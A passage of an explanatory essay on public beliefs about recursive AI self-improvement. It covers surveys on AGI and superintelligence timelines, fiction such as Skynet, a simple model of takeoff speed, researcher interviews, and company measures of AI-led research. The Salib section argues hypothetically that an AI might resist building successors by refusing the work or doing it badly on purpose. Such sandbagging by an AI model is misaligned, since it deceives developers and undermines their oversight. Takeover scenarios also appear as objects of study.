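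More than one explanation can be true. If the company trained its new model on conversations that included hers, the model learned from her and engineers released a new version. If an AI system wrote most of the code for that release and engineers checked it, "engineers did it" and "AI did it" are both partly right. Choosing between those two would require knowing whether the improvement would have continued without the engineers. Only the company could find that out, and even its staff might disagree. The teacher will probably settle on whichever explanation she already found most natural.

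### Why experience rarely corrects a theory

The feed experiment by Popowski and colleagues suggests when experience will lead people to an accurate theory. Participants predicted an algorithm well only when it was *available* (its idea came easily to mind and they could notice the signals it used), *compact* (it followed a single idea) and *aligned* (it applied that idea much as they would). They were right 85 percent of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54 percent of the time when it failed at least one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An algorithm that ranked posts by their share of commas was simple, but hardly anyone worked it out because few thought to look at commas.

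Participants who could not find the real rule usually fell back on a familiar one. Among those whose feeds did not use likes, replies or other engagement, 44 percent still believed that engagement affected the ranking. Some wrong theories seemed to work. One woman predicted that the post with fewer words would rank higher and was right 87 percent of the time, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. More than 50 participants responded to a wrong prediction by adding another factor to their theory. They seldom said how the factors combined, which made the new theory harder to use but also harder to disprove.

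The public sees none of the signals it would need to understand self-improvement inside AI companies, such as the companies' experiments or how work is divided between staff and AI systems. But the idea of a machine that improves itself is familiar from films. This may be a particularly bad combination, because people in Popowski and colleagues' experiment explained hidden rules with whatever idea came most easily to mind. Applying that result to AI research is an inference, since the experiment covered only feeds of political posts, in a single online session, with algorithms that did not change.

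People learn much more from experience when they find out whether they were right. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), teams of three to five middle school students chatted anonymously with an equal number of AI impostors, each imitating one of the students. The students voted on who was a machine, and a final screen showed them the answer. They got better with repeated play, even as the impostors became more personalized, because they relied less on writing style and more on things that only their classmates would know. The study was small, but the students got feedback that the public lacks, since people aren't shown which parts of a new model an AI system designed.

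Ordinary chatbot use doesn't provide this kind of correction either. *GenAI-101* surveyed 568 undergraduates, about 60 percent of whom regularly used chatbots for academic work, and found that students often overestimated what the tools could do. Those who knew more about how generative AI works judged its abilities more accurately. This correlation doesn't show that the knowledge improved their judgment, but it suggests that explaining how the tools work may help when practice alone doesn't.

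The public does get feedback, because new models are often visibly better than old ones. A person who thought that chatbots would never do reliable arithmetic can find out that she was wrong. Repeated jumps could also undermine the theory that programmers write every ability by hand, since the abilities may arrive faster than seems possible for hand-written rules. Such feedback corrects beliefs about what AI can do and how quickly it changes, but people can learn much less from it about the cause. A large jump might come from AI systems doing the research, but also from more money, more computing power or a good idea from a human engineer. Even a steady acceleration, if people could recognize one, would fit several of these causes.

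### Fiction and news

In the film *Terminator 2*, a military computer called Skynet learns at an ever faster rate, becomes self-aware and attacks humanity when its operators try to switch it off. For a viewer with no other source, this plot can supply a theory of self-improvement, with a cause, a speed and an outcome. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, showed clips from the film to focus groups at the University of Texas and then surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. When asked to describe AI in one word, 37 percent of respondents thought of robots or androids. When asked which images came to mind, 53 percent chose helpful robots and 43 percent chose killer robots.

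A 2018 study of AI narratives by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and others, cited by Nader and colleagues, found the same range. Stories about AI tend toward utopian or dystopian extremes, in which machines either free people from work and fulfill their desires or enslave and destroy them. Slow, partial improvement under human direction makes a less interesting plot. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert praised the "wonderful stories" in books about advanced AI by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, but warned that a danger that is easy to talk about is not necessarily the greatest one.

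It is harder to establish whether fiction changes what people believe. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 19 percent of respondents said that AI could take over the world. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to say this than people who did not. Finding the entertainment realistic did seem to matter. Of those who thought it depicted AI realistically, 24 percent believed a takeover was possible, compared with 19 percent of those who thought it did not. Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant relationship, but with 455 people in one group and 175 in the other, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

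Even a solid difference could mean either that films persuade people that a takeover is possible or that people who already think so find the films realistic. Believing the films also doesn't seem to make people gloomy about AI. Among those who took a side on AI's future, 83 percent of those who found its portrayal in films realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 percent of those who found it unrealistic. The data also come from before ChatGPT, when many respondents had little experience of AI to compare with a film.

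People often say that fiction influenced them. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents said science fiction had affected their views of AI at least slightly, though only 16 called the influence extreme. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and Reddit forums, some devoted to science fiction or AI. At least 41 had doctorates, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. People may also be poor judges of what influenced them.

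Viewers can draw on a film for their theories without accepting its plot. One of Nader's focus group participants took doomsday scenarios seriously but rejected the film's version. They expected a superintelligent AI to be brilliant in one way and "extremely stupid" in another, and to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimize some product. Fiction can also make AI seem unreal. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes a participant in a focus group about medical AI who first learned of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it to be "a fantasy world". Someone who first encountered self-improving AI in the same films might dismiss a real report about it as fantasy.

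The news covers real systems, but its effect on people's theories is no clearer. In Nader's survey, people who followed AI in the news were more likely than others to think it could take jobs or conduct surveillance, but so were people who learned about it from entertainment, and many respondents used both. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' strongest concern about AI science was its potential for unintended consequences, and that their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025 as more of them used AI. The researchers note that this concern fits the media's growing attention to the dangers of AI, but leave open whether the coverage caused it. News about AI research can leave people generally alarmed without telling them how AI improves.

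### Elite cues

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how an elite cue can change before it reaches the public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton and many other prominent researchers, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, announced proposals for governing AI and said that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it". Guterres presented the warning as the view of scientists and experts in general, although experts disagreed about whether AGI would threaten humanity and whether AI would transform society at all.

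In 2026, employees and leaders of AI companies continued to warn publicly about the risks of what they were building. These cues are unusually valuable because insiders can see research that the public can't. An engineer who reports that an AI system now runs experiments once done by colleagues is giving evidence about self-improvement, but a forecast of what such systems will do in ten years is not the same kind of evidence. Fisher and Severini argue that experts' disagreements about the long-term future rest largely on their beliefs about history and technological change, and Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament. People who adopt an expert's forecast may therefore be adopting something like another person's folk theory.

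How people take a warning also depends on what they think of the person giving it. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accused some people who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would protect their own companies from competition. They also quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress that people in public and policy debates often treat talk of AGI as a science fiction dream or a marketing ploy. A listener who thinks AI companies exaggerate to attract investors will hear an executive's warning as an advertisement. Someone who thinks companies usually hide dangers may find the same warning alarming, because it appears to go against the company's interests.

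Elite cues can also spread a conclusion without an explanation. A person may learn from a warning that AI could escape human control and still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Nobody appears to have measured how the warnings of 2026 affected lay theories of self-improvement. A poll showing that fear grew after the warnings would not show whether those theories changed, since people could have become more afraid without changing their idea of how AI gets better.

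### An experiment with short videos

Most of the evidence so far comes from interviews and surveys, which can't separate the effect of a message from the kind of person who seeks it out. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* avoids this problem by assigning messages at random. Its analysis covers 470 American adults without specialized knowledge of AI or computer science, recruited in November 2024. About a quarter watched no video. The rest watched one of three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data. Only one section differed, describing how the models generate text, what tasks they suit, or how they might serve as social partners.

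Participants then rated language models from 1 to 7 on each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities rose from 4.47 to 5.00 and ratings of emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15, while ratings of bodily capacities such as tiredness did not change. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions that went beyond what they had heard.

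These changes are modest, and even after the companion video, people rated emotional capacities very low on average. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on beliefs about mental capacities, perhaps because most participants already thought of language models in those terms. Watching any of the videos raised people's average confidence in their ratings from 4.47 to 4.95, so a short explanation can make people more confident in their beliefs without changing those beliefs much.

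The researchers repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new participants and a shorter list of ten capacities. The companion video had much the same effect, although participants overall rated language models' cognitive capacities somewhat lower than before. This time participants also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot called Theta, whose replies were sometimes wrong or contradicted themselves. The video people watched did not significantly affect how often they followed Theta's answers overall. But those who had seen the machine video agreed less often with replies that contradicted themselves (57 percent, compared with 62 percent for all participants).

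The experiment shows that a message can change what people believe about AI, at least for a few minutes. It didn't test whether the change lasts, or what happens when people hear conflicting messages from sources they trust to different degrees. It also measured only beliefs about minds, not whether participants expected AI to build its successors or how dangerous they thought it was.

Experience with Theta may have weakened the companion video's effect. Among people who watched the video, those who used Theta before giving their ratings rated cognitive capacities at 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 for those who gave their ratings first. The analysis was exploratory, and Theta made more mistakes than most real chatbots would. Still, these viewers could compare what they had seen in the video with a chatbot's answers, whereas after a video about AI systems designing their successors, they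 would have nothing comparable to try out.

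## What the public expects of AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

People can disagree about whether AGI will ever exist, when it will arrive, and how soon superintelligence would follow. Surveys often don't separate these beliefs. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence is five years away might expect AGI next year and superintelligence four years later, or AGI in nearly five years and then a takeoff of a few weeks. The length of that gap is the best clue to what the person thinks about self-improvement, because human engineers could do most of the work in four years but not in a few weeks. Pollsters have repeatedly asked about dates since 2017, but they have rarely asked how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be.

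### An American survey that asked about takeoff

The most direct evidence comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It reached them through text messages and a survey panel, and weighted the results to match the population. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that led a 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful models, published the findings.

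Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", the survey's version of AGI, and "superhuman AI", its version of superintelligence. Expert-level AI could, for example, run a scientific project from start to finish without guidance, and superhuman AI could design better AI systems. Respondents estimated when each would exist by choosing "already exists", one of five ranges of years, "never" or "not sure".

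According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49 percent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Very few thought either would never exist. Yet Bryson Gillette also reports that "few" thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

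It may be too strong to say that few people expect a quick transition. Respondents rated its likelihood from 0 to 100, and Bryson Gillette broke the answers down by how well people knew what AI can already do. The shares who thought it very likely appear to be 42 percent of those with high knowledge, 31 percent of the middle group and 20 percent of those with low knowledge, or about 32 percent of adults when weighted by group size. "Very likely" seems to mean a rating above 80, because the matching figures for whether AI would cause significant harm without safeguards average about 52 percent, and the firm says half of Americans think such harm very likely. If so, nearly a third of adults were quite confident of a quick transition, not counting those who gave it a rating of 65 or 75.

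### Three years, but not "quickly"

Even so, people's answers about dates and takeoff seem to conflict. If about half of Americans expect expert-level AI within two years and about half expect superhuman AI within five, the typical gap would be about three years. That is short for such a large change, and one might expect more people to call it quick.

The simplest explanation is that people do not consider three years quick. The survey's description mentioned weeks or months, as specialists do when they talk about a fast takeoff. A respondent could therefore expect a three-year gap and still reject a quick transition without contradicting herself.

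She might also have objected to the idea that one kind of AI would *lead to* the other. If she believes that programmers write every ability by hand, she could expect them to finish expert-level AI in two years and superhuman AI three years later, without the first system helping to build the second. That view is probably not rare, given how many Americans told Eom and colleagues that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. Her dates would then reflect confidence in engineers, and she would doubt takeoff because she doesn't believe AI can improve itself.

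Possibly no respondent expects the three-year gap, either. It comes from comparing two totals, and different sets of people can produce the same totals. Suppose that in one group of 100, 49 people expect expert-level AI within two years and superhuman AI a few years after that, while the other 51 expect neither for decades. In another group, 49 people expect expert-level AI within two years but doubt that superhuman AI will arrive this century, and a different 49 expect both to arrive together in about four years. Both groups would match the published figures, but nobody in the second group expects a three-year gap. Comparing each respondent's two dates would show the gap that person expects, but only roughly, because the answers were ranges. Someone who chose "1-2 years" and then "3-5 years" could expect a gap of anywhere from one to four years.

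Some respondents were surely guessing. A person with no opinion might pick an early date for expert-level AI and then pick the next option on the list for superhuman AI because it sounds harder. The option after "1-2 years" was "3-5 years", so this habit alone could produce much of the pattern, even if nobody had thought about how AI improves.

Another American poll from the same month shows how loosely people can answer such questions. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely several predictions were to come true at some point. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. These shares add up to 124 percent, so at least about a quarter of respondents must have called both predictions likely. Both could come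 true, since a machine might escape control without being smarter than people, but few of those respondents can have had that in mind. Pollsters have long known that people tend to agree with statements put to them one at a time, and this poll offered no "not sure" option.

Either the different meanings of "quickly" and "lead to" or guessing would be enough to explain the American results, and the published figures can't show how much each contributed. A better survey would ask people how long superhuman AI would take to arrive after expert-level AI, let them answer in weeks, months or years, and then ask who or what would do the work of getting from one to the other.

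Another possible explanation, unrelated to the wording, is that exponential growth bias makes it hard for people to picture a process that keeps speeding up, even when they accept each step in it.

### What respondents had just read

The description of superhuman AI told respondents that many AI researchers expected a rapid transition from expert-level AI, "potentially within months or even weeks", because expert-level systems could speed up their own improvement. This gave respondents a short argument for a fast takeoff and an elite cue in its favor. The argument was probably new to many people. In a 2024 poll by Dupont, Ali and colleagues (*What does the public think about AI?*), 44 percent of Americans said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create superintelligence.

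The most obvious risk is that this passage raised the share of people who expected a quick transition. A short video was enough to change what people believed about language models, and citing researchers may persuade people more than a narrator does. If so, fewer than a third of Americans would have been confident of a quick transition without the passage, and the doubts of the rest are more striking because they had just read that experts disagreed with them.

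But the passage could also have lowered the share. Its mention of weeks set a demanding standard for "quickly", so someone who would otherwise have called two years quick might not have. The same description called the technology controversial and warned of "extreme risks", which may have made some readers suspicious of everything in it.

The passage may also have affected the dates respondents gave. Respondents learned that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were "actively working" on expert-level AI, and that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI. People who know that large companies are working on something are likely to expect it sooner. To measure any of these effects, Bryson Gillette would have had to leave the passage out for a random half of the sample. Because it didn't, the survey is better evidence of how Americans respond to the case for a fast takeoff than of what they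 believed before they heard it.

### Why Swedes gave such different answers

Swedes were far more skeptical a year earlier. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October 2024. Of a random sample of 4,046 adults, 1,026 responded, online or on paper. Seventy-two percent thought AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do "all types of jobs" as well as humans. Only 12 or 13 percent expected this within ten years (the paper's text and table differ). Yet 83 percent expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs.

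Much of the difference probably comes from the milestone each survey used. Bryson Gillette described expert-level AI as doing work with information, such as research, writing software, drafting contracts and teaching, whereas "all types of jobs" also includes plumbing and looking after toddlers. A person could reasonably expect an AI scientist in two years but think a robot plumber will never exist. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that even specialists' forecasts depend on this distinction. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the corresponding date was 2116.

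The question format also made it easier for Swedes to express skepticism. They first had to choose whether AI would or would not lead to such machines, and only those who thought it would then gave a date. Unsure respondents may have chosen "will not" as the more cautious answer. Americans saw a single list on which "never" came after six possible dates, and they could also say they were unsure. The Swedish survey also did not describe advanced AI or the companies building it.

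The samples differed too. Mailing a paper questionnaire to people who had not answered online probably brought in some who seldom use computers. But only a quarter of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Bryson Gillette describes its respondents as randomly selected, but people who answer surveys through a panel or a link in a text message are probably more comfortable with technology than average.

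AI's considerable improvement in the year between the surveys can't be the main reason, because in 2024 Americans already expected human-level AI soon. Dupont and colleagues asked that spring when an AI "as smart as a human" was likely, and 28 percent thought it already existed, while 55 percent expected it by the end of the 2030s.

Swedes and Americans may also really think differently. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on public opinion in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and found notable differences between countries, with people in China and India often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons. They also warn that results depend heavily on question wording, sample and timing. No two of these surveys asked the same question in both Sweden and the United States, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to nationality. A survey could answer this fairly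 cheaply by asking a random half of each country's sample about "all types of jobs" and the other half about "expert-level" work.

More Swedish respondents expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control (34 percent) than expected machines that could do every job as well as a human (28 percent). If superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, the second figure should be at least as high as the first. At least some respondents must have imagined a machine that can outwit humanity but can't do every job as well as a human. They may have been thinking of an intelligence without a body, or of a machine from a film.

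The idea of a takeoff makes sense only to someone who expects AGI to come before superintelligence, and some of the Swedes apparently did not. Others may have linked the two, since the dates given by people who expected both had a correlation of 0.70, the highest for any pair of developments in the survey. However, all the pairs had positive correlations, which suggests that some people give later dates than others for everything.

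### Earlier polls

Pollsters had been asking Americans about systems similar to AGI and superintelligence for years before the Future of Life Institute ran what it believed was the first large public US survey on the subject. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey in which 2,000 people estimated the probability that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median estimate was 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068.

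When the researchers combined the answers into a single forecast, Americans expected an even chance of such machines by 2026. AI experts, using a stricter definition, had recently said 2061. The difference in definition did not seem to explain the gap, because a 2017 pilot survey that described human-level AI differently also produced earlier dates than the experts gave. However, the public's median answer of 54 percent may partly reflect guessing, since people who have no idea often choose the middle of the scale. Experts' forecasts have since moved closer to the public's, from 2061 to 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

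In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research organization, surveyed people about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence without defining the terms. Its *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives median forecasts of two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. Another summary of the results, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, explains that these medians exclude everyone who answered "never", which makes the public seem more certain than it was.

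Specialists often treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing, yet respondents expected them three years apart. They also expected human-level AI and superintelligence at the same time, which would mean an instant takeoff, but they were more likely reacting to the sound of unfamiliar terms. Specialized forecasters' predictions can also be inconsistent. In late 2023, predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus implied that superintelligence would arrive four years before AGI, because different questions used different definitions.

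Dupont and colleagues defined superintelligence as at least ten times the human level of intelligence. About half of Americans expected this by the end of the 2040s, and a similar share expected AI to match a human roughly a decade earlier. Taken at face value, that is a much slower takeoff than the three years in the 2025 survey. But it is unclear what "ten times as intelligent" means, and more than 40 percent of respondents thought an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a person.

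| Survey | Year | What people had to date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI, US | 2018 | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028 |
| Sentience Institute, US | 2023 | "AGI", with no definition | Median of 2 years, leaving out "never" |
| Dupont and colleagues, US | 2024 | An AI "as smart as a human" | 55% by the end of the 2030s |
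| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden | 2024 | Computers or robots as good as humans at all types of jobs | 12 or 13% within 10 years, 72% never |
| Bryson Gillette, US | 2025 | AI as good as skilled experts at a wide range of tasks | 49% within 2 years |

Because every row has a different milestone, the table can't show whether expectations have changed. Dupont and colleagues offer the best comparison over time. They had asked the same question a year earlier and got almost the same answer, 56 percent by the end of the 2030s. ChatGPT went from a novelty to a household name between the two surveys, so the dates people give seem to depend only weakly on the news.

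### What newer polls add

Polls from 2026 are mostly about the pace of AI development. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, similar to the 51 percent who said so to Dupont and colleagues two years earlier. YouGov (2026) found in late May that 65 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 1 percent too slowly. People can think AI is advancing too quickly regardless of what they believe about self-improvement. For example, someone may think so because she worries about losing her job to AI, even if she is sure that engineers control every step.

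*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" with good records in earlier tournaments. In April and May, it asked them when AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. The public also expected AI to manage tasks of about three hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organization METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

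The public predicted slower progress than the experts here, although it has usually expected AGI much earlier. The panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Laypeople seem to expect a vague milestone soon, perhaps because they set a low bar for it, but they may expect AI to achieve a specific and difficult task later than experts do.

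Their forecasts of AI's impact fit this explanation. On a scale that ranks technologies by importance to society, the public placed AI in 2040 at 7.25 on average, close to credit cards (7). Experts placed it at 8.06, close to electricity (8). Many Americans may therefore expect "AGI" or "expert-level AI" within a few years without expecting the upheaval that specialists associate with it. However, most of the panel's public members had taken part in earlier research, and they probably follow AI more closely than the general public.

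Experts' dates are not a reliable standard for judging the public's. In late 2025 the same panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute designed that round of questions around the possibility that AI would set off an explosion in its own abilities, but asked only about indirect signs such as programming scores, hiring and data centers. One question asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The public's median answer was 2031, and the experts' was 2032.

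### Inevitable, and with few safeguards

Many Americans expect advanced AI but don't want it developed the way they think it will be. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 75 percent thought expert-level AI would be developed, and 15 percent thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67 and 23 percent. About half expected companies to develop expert-level AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, and this was also the most common expectation for superhuman AI. Only 5 percent thought either technology should be developed as quickly as possible.

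The 23 percent who expected something to prevent superhuman AI included people who thought the technology would fall short and people who thought the government would step in. Someone who thinks of AI as a database that can never outgrow its contents would be in the first group, and could be relaxed about AI without trusting the government.

People who expect superhuman AI may also have very different reasons. One person may think that competition between companies makes it unstoppable, and another that AI will soon improve itself whatever the companies do. On the first view, binding rules on every company could still change the outcome, but on the second, rules might come too late unless they took effect before AI began improving itself. Bryson Gillette did not ask respondents for their reasons, so the fact that they expect superhuman AI is poor evidence that they believe in self-improvement.

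Whether more knowledgeable people were more or less likely to expect superhuman AI depended on how the firm measured knowledge. Among people who knew the most about what AI can already do, 77 percent expected it, compared with 54 percent of those who knew the least. But among people who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge, only 59 percent expected it and 36 percent thought something would prevent it, compared with 70 percent and 17 percent of those who claimed only a basic understanding.

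## Why accelerating improvement is hard to judge

The length of a takeoff depends largely on how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and small differences in that speedup matter a great deal. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes *k* times as long as the one before. If *k* is 0.7, the first five generations take 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 months, or about 33 months in total. If *k* is 1, they take 60 months. If *k* is above 1, each generation takes longer than the last and progress slows.

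For any *k* other than 1, *n* generations take a total of 12 × (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*) months. When *k* is below 1, *k*ⁿ shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the total never exceeds 12 / (1 − *k*) months. For *k* = 0.7, that limit is 40 months, so even a hundred generations would take less time than that.

| *k* | Second generation (months) | First five | First ten | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
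| 0.7 | 8.4 | 33 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 49 | 78 | 120 |
| 1 | 12 | 60 | 120 | None |
| 1.1 | 13.2 | 73 | 191 | None |

The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 start out almost the same. The second generation arrives about five weeks early in one and five weeks late in the other, a difference that a late shipment of chips could explain. By the tenth generation, the gap is more than nine years. The first few releases would therefore give someone very little evidence for estimating *k*.

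The example leaves out steps that may take a fixed time however capable the AI is, such as building a data center or waiting for a long training run to finish. If three of the first 12 months are fixed and only the other nine shrink by a *k* of 0.7, five generations take 40 months instead of 33. The total time also no longer has a limit, because every generation takes at least three months. If each generation adds less ability than the last, generations could arrive faster and faster without any acceleration in what AI can do. *k* could also change, falling as AI takes over more of the research or rising as good ideas run out.

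### What *k* depends on

Specialists who disagree about recursive self-improvement disagree largely about whether *k*, the time each generation takes relative to the last, is below 1 and would stay there. Two people can agree on how much AI helps researchers and still disagree about *k*. Suppose each generation lets researchers work twice as fast, but progress depends equally on their work and on the computing power for their experiments, which stays the same. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, progress then speeds up by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two), so *k* is about 0.7. But the easiest ideas tend to come first, so later generations may take more research. If each generation takes 1.2 times as much research as the last, *k* rises to 0.85. If it takes 1.5 times as much, *k* is 1.06, and progress slows even though the researchers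 keep getting faster.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked for leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet in 16 of the interviews, researchers raised technical doubts that growth would be explosive. Researchers can evidently take the process seriously without being confident that *k* is low.

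Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The participants' explanations for this split sound much like the ways lay people form their theories. A former company researcher said that insiders had watched AI improve and seen earlier objections proved wrong. A doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that people who already believe in automated AI research tend to join the companies, and that companies have a reason to exaggerate to investors.

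The interviews can't show how common each view is among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, choosing some for their publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and finding others through recommendations. The interviews also took place before the 2026 company figures came out.

### Computing power, data and ideas

Limits on computing power came up in 11 of the 25 interviews. Researchers have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and an AI that proposes ten times as many methods would still have to test them on the same chips. Some participants thought companies could solve this with more hardware, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) accepts part of the argument. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers'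 effort, and says computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

The researcher Thomas Kwa makes a related point about programming. Faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of the working time, for example, even instant coding could at most double output.

Limits on data came up in five interviews. One company researcher thought data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". A model that has already trained on much of what people have written needs something new to learn from. AlphaGo Zero generated new data by playing against itself, but the rules of Go determine who wins. AI today has no comparable rule for judging which line of research will look important in two years.

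Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Anthropic tested a similar kind of judgment by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This weakens the argument that ideas will be harder to automate, although choosing the next step in a project is probably easier than choosing the project.

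### An AI that would avoid improving itself

Some lay people may doubt that AI will improve itself because they think it wants nothing. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib also doubts it, but he assumes that an advanced AI would pursue goals and argues that these goals would give it good reason to leave itself as it is. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" to describe how such a system would act, without assuming that it has feelings.

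People have reason to fear an AI that is more capable than they are and has different goals. An AI that built a more capable successor would have the same reason to fear it, because training does not reliably produce the goals the trainer intends. In Salib's example, engineers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting, which is useless to the first AI. The two would compete for metal, and the successor would probably win. The first AI could avoid this by copying its real goals into the successor, but it would have to find them among billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to do that.

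According to Salib, the outcome depends on the order in which AI becomes able to recognize this danger, improve itself, and give a successor the right goals, which specialists call alignment. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest. In that case, AI would reach roughly human ability and, given the choice, stop there until it had solved alignment. Salib grants that rival AIs might race each other anyway, as companies do, but expects them to be better than people at agreeing not to.

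The argument applies best to an AI that decides whether to build a successor. In 2026, companies make that decision and assign parts of the work to their AI systems. To slow this down, an AI would have to refuse the work or do it badly on purpose. An AI might also see little danger in a successor only slightly more capable than itself, yet many such steps could add up to a large increase in capability. Salib doesn't claim that self-improvement is impossible, and acknowledges that people could build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI.

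### How much AI research AI does

Outsiders can learn about these questions only from what the companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. The companies published more in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September, presents its figures as a way for the public to follow to what extent AI is building its own next version.

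Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

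The estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development depends partly on Claude's own judgment. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rater placed it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. If the rater overstates Claude's role, the true share is below 26 percent, but a steady bias could hardly produce such a steep rise in the share. The index also weights tasks by how long they take people, so leading a quarter of the work doesn't mean producing a quarter of the progress, since a single good idea may contribute more than months of routine testing.

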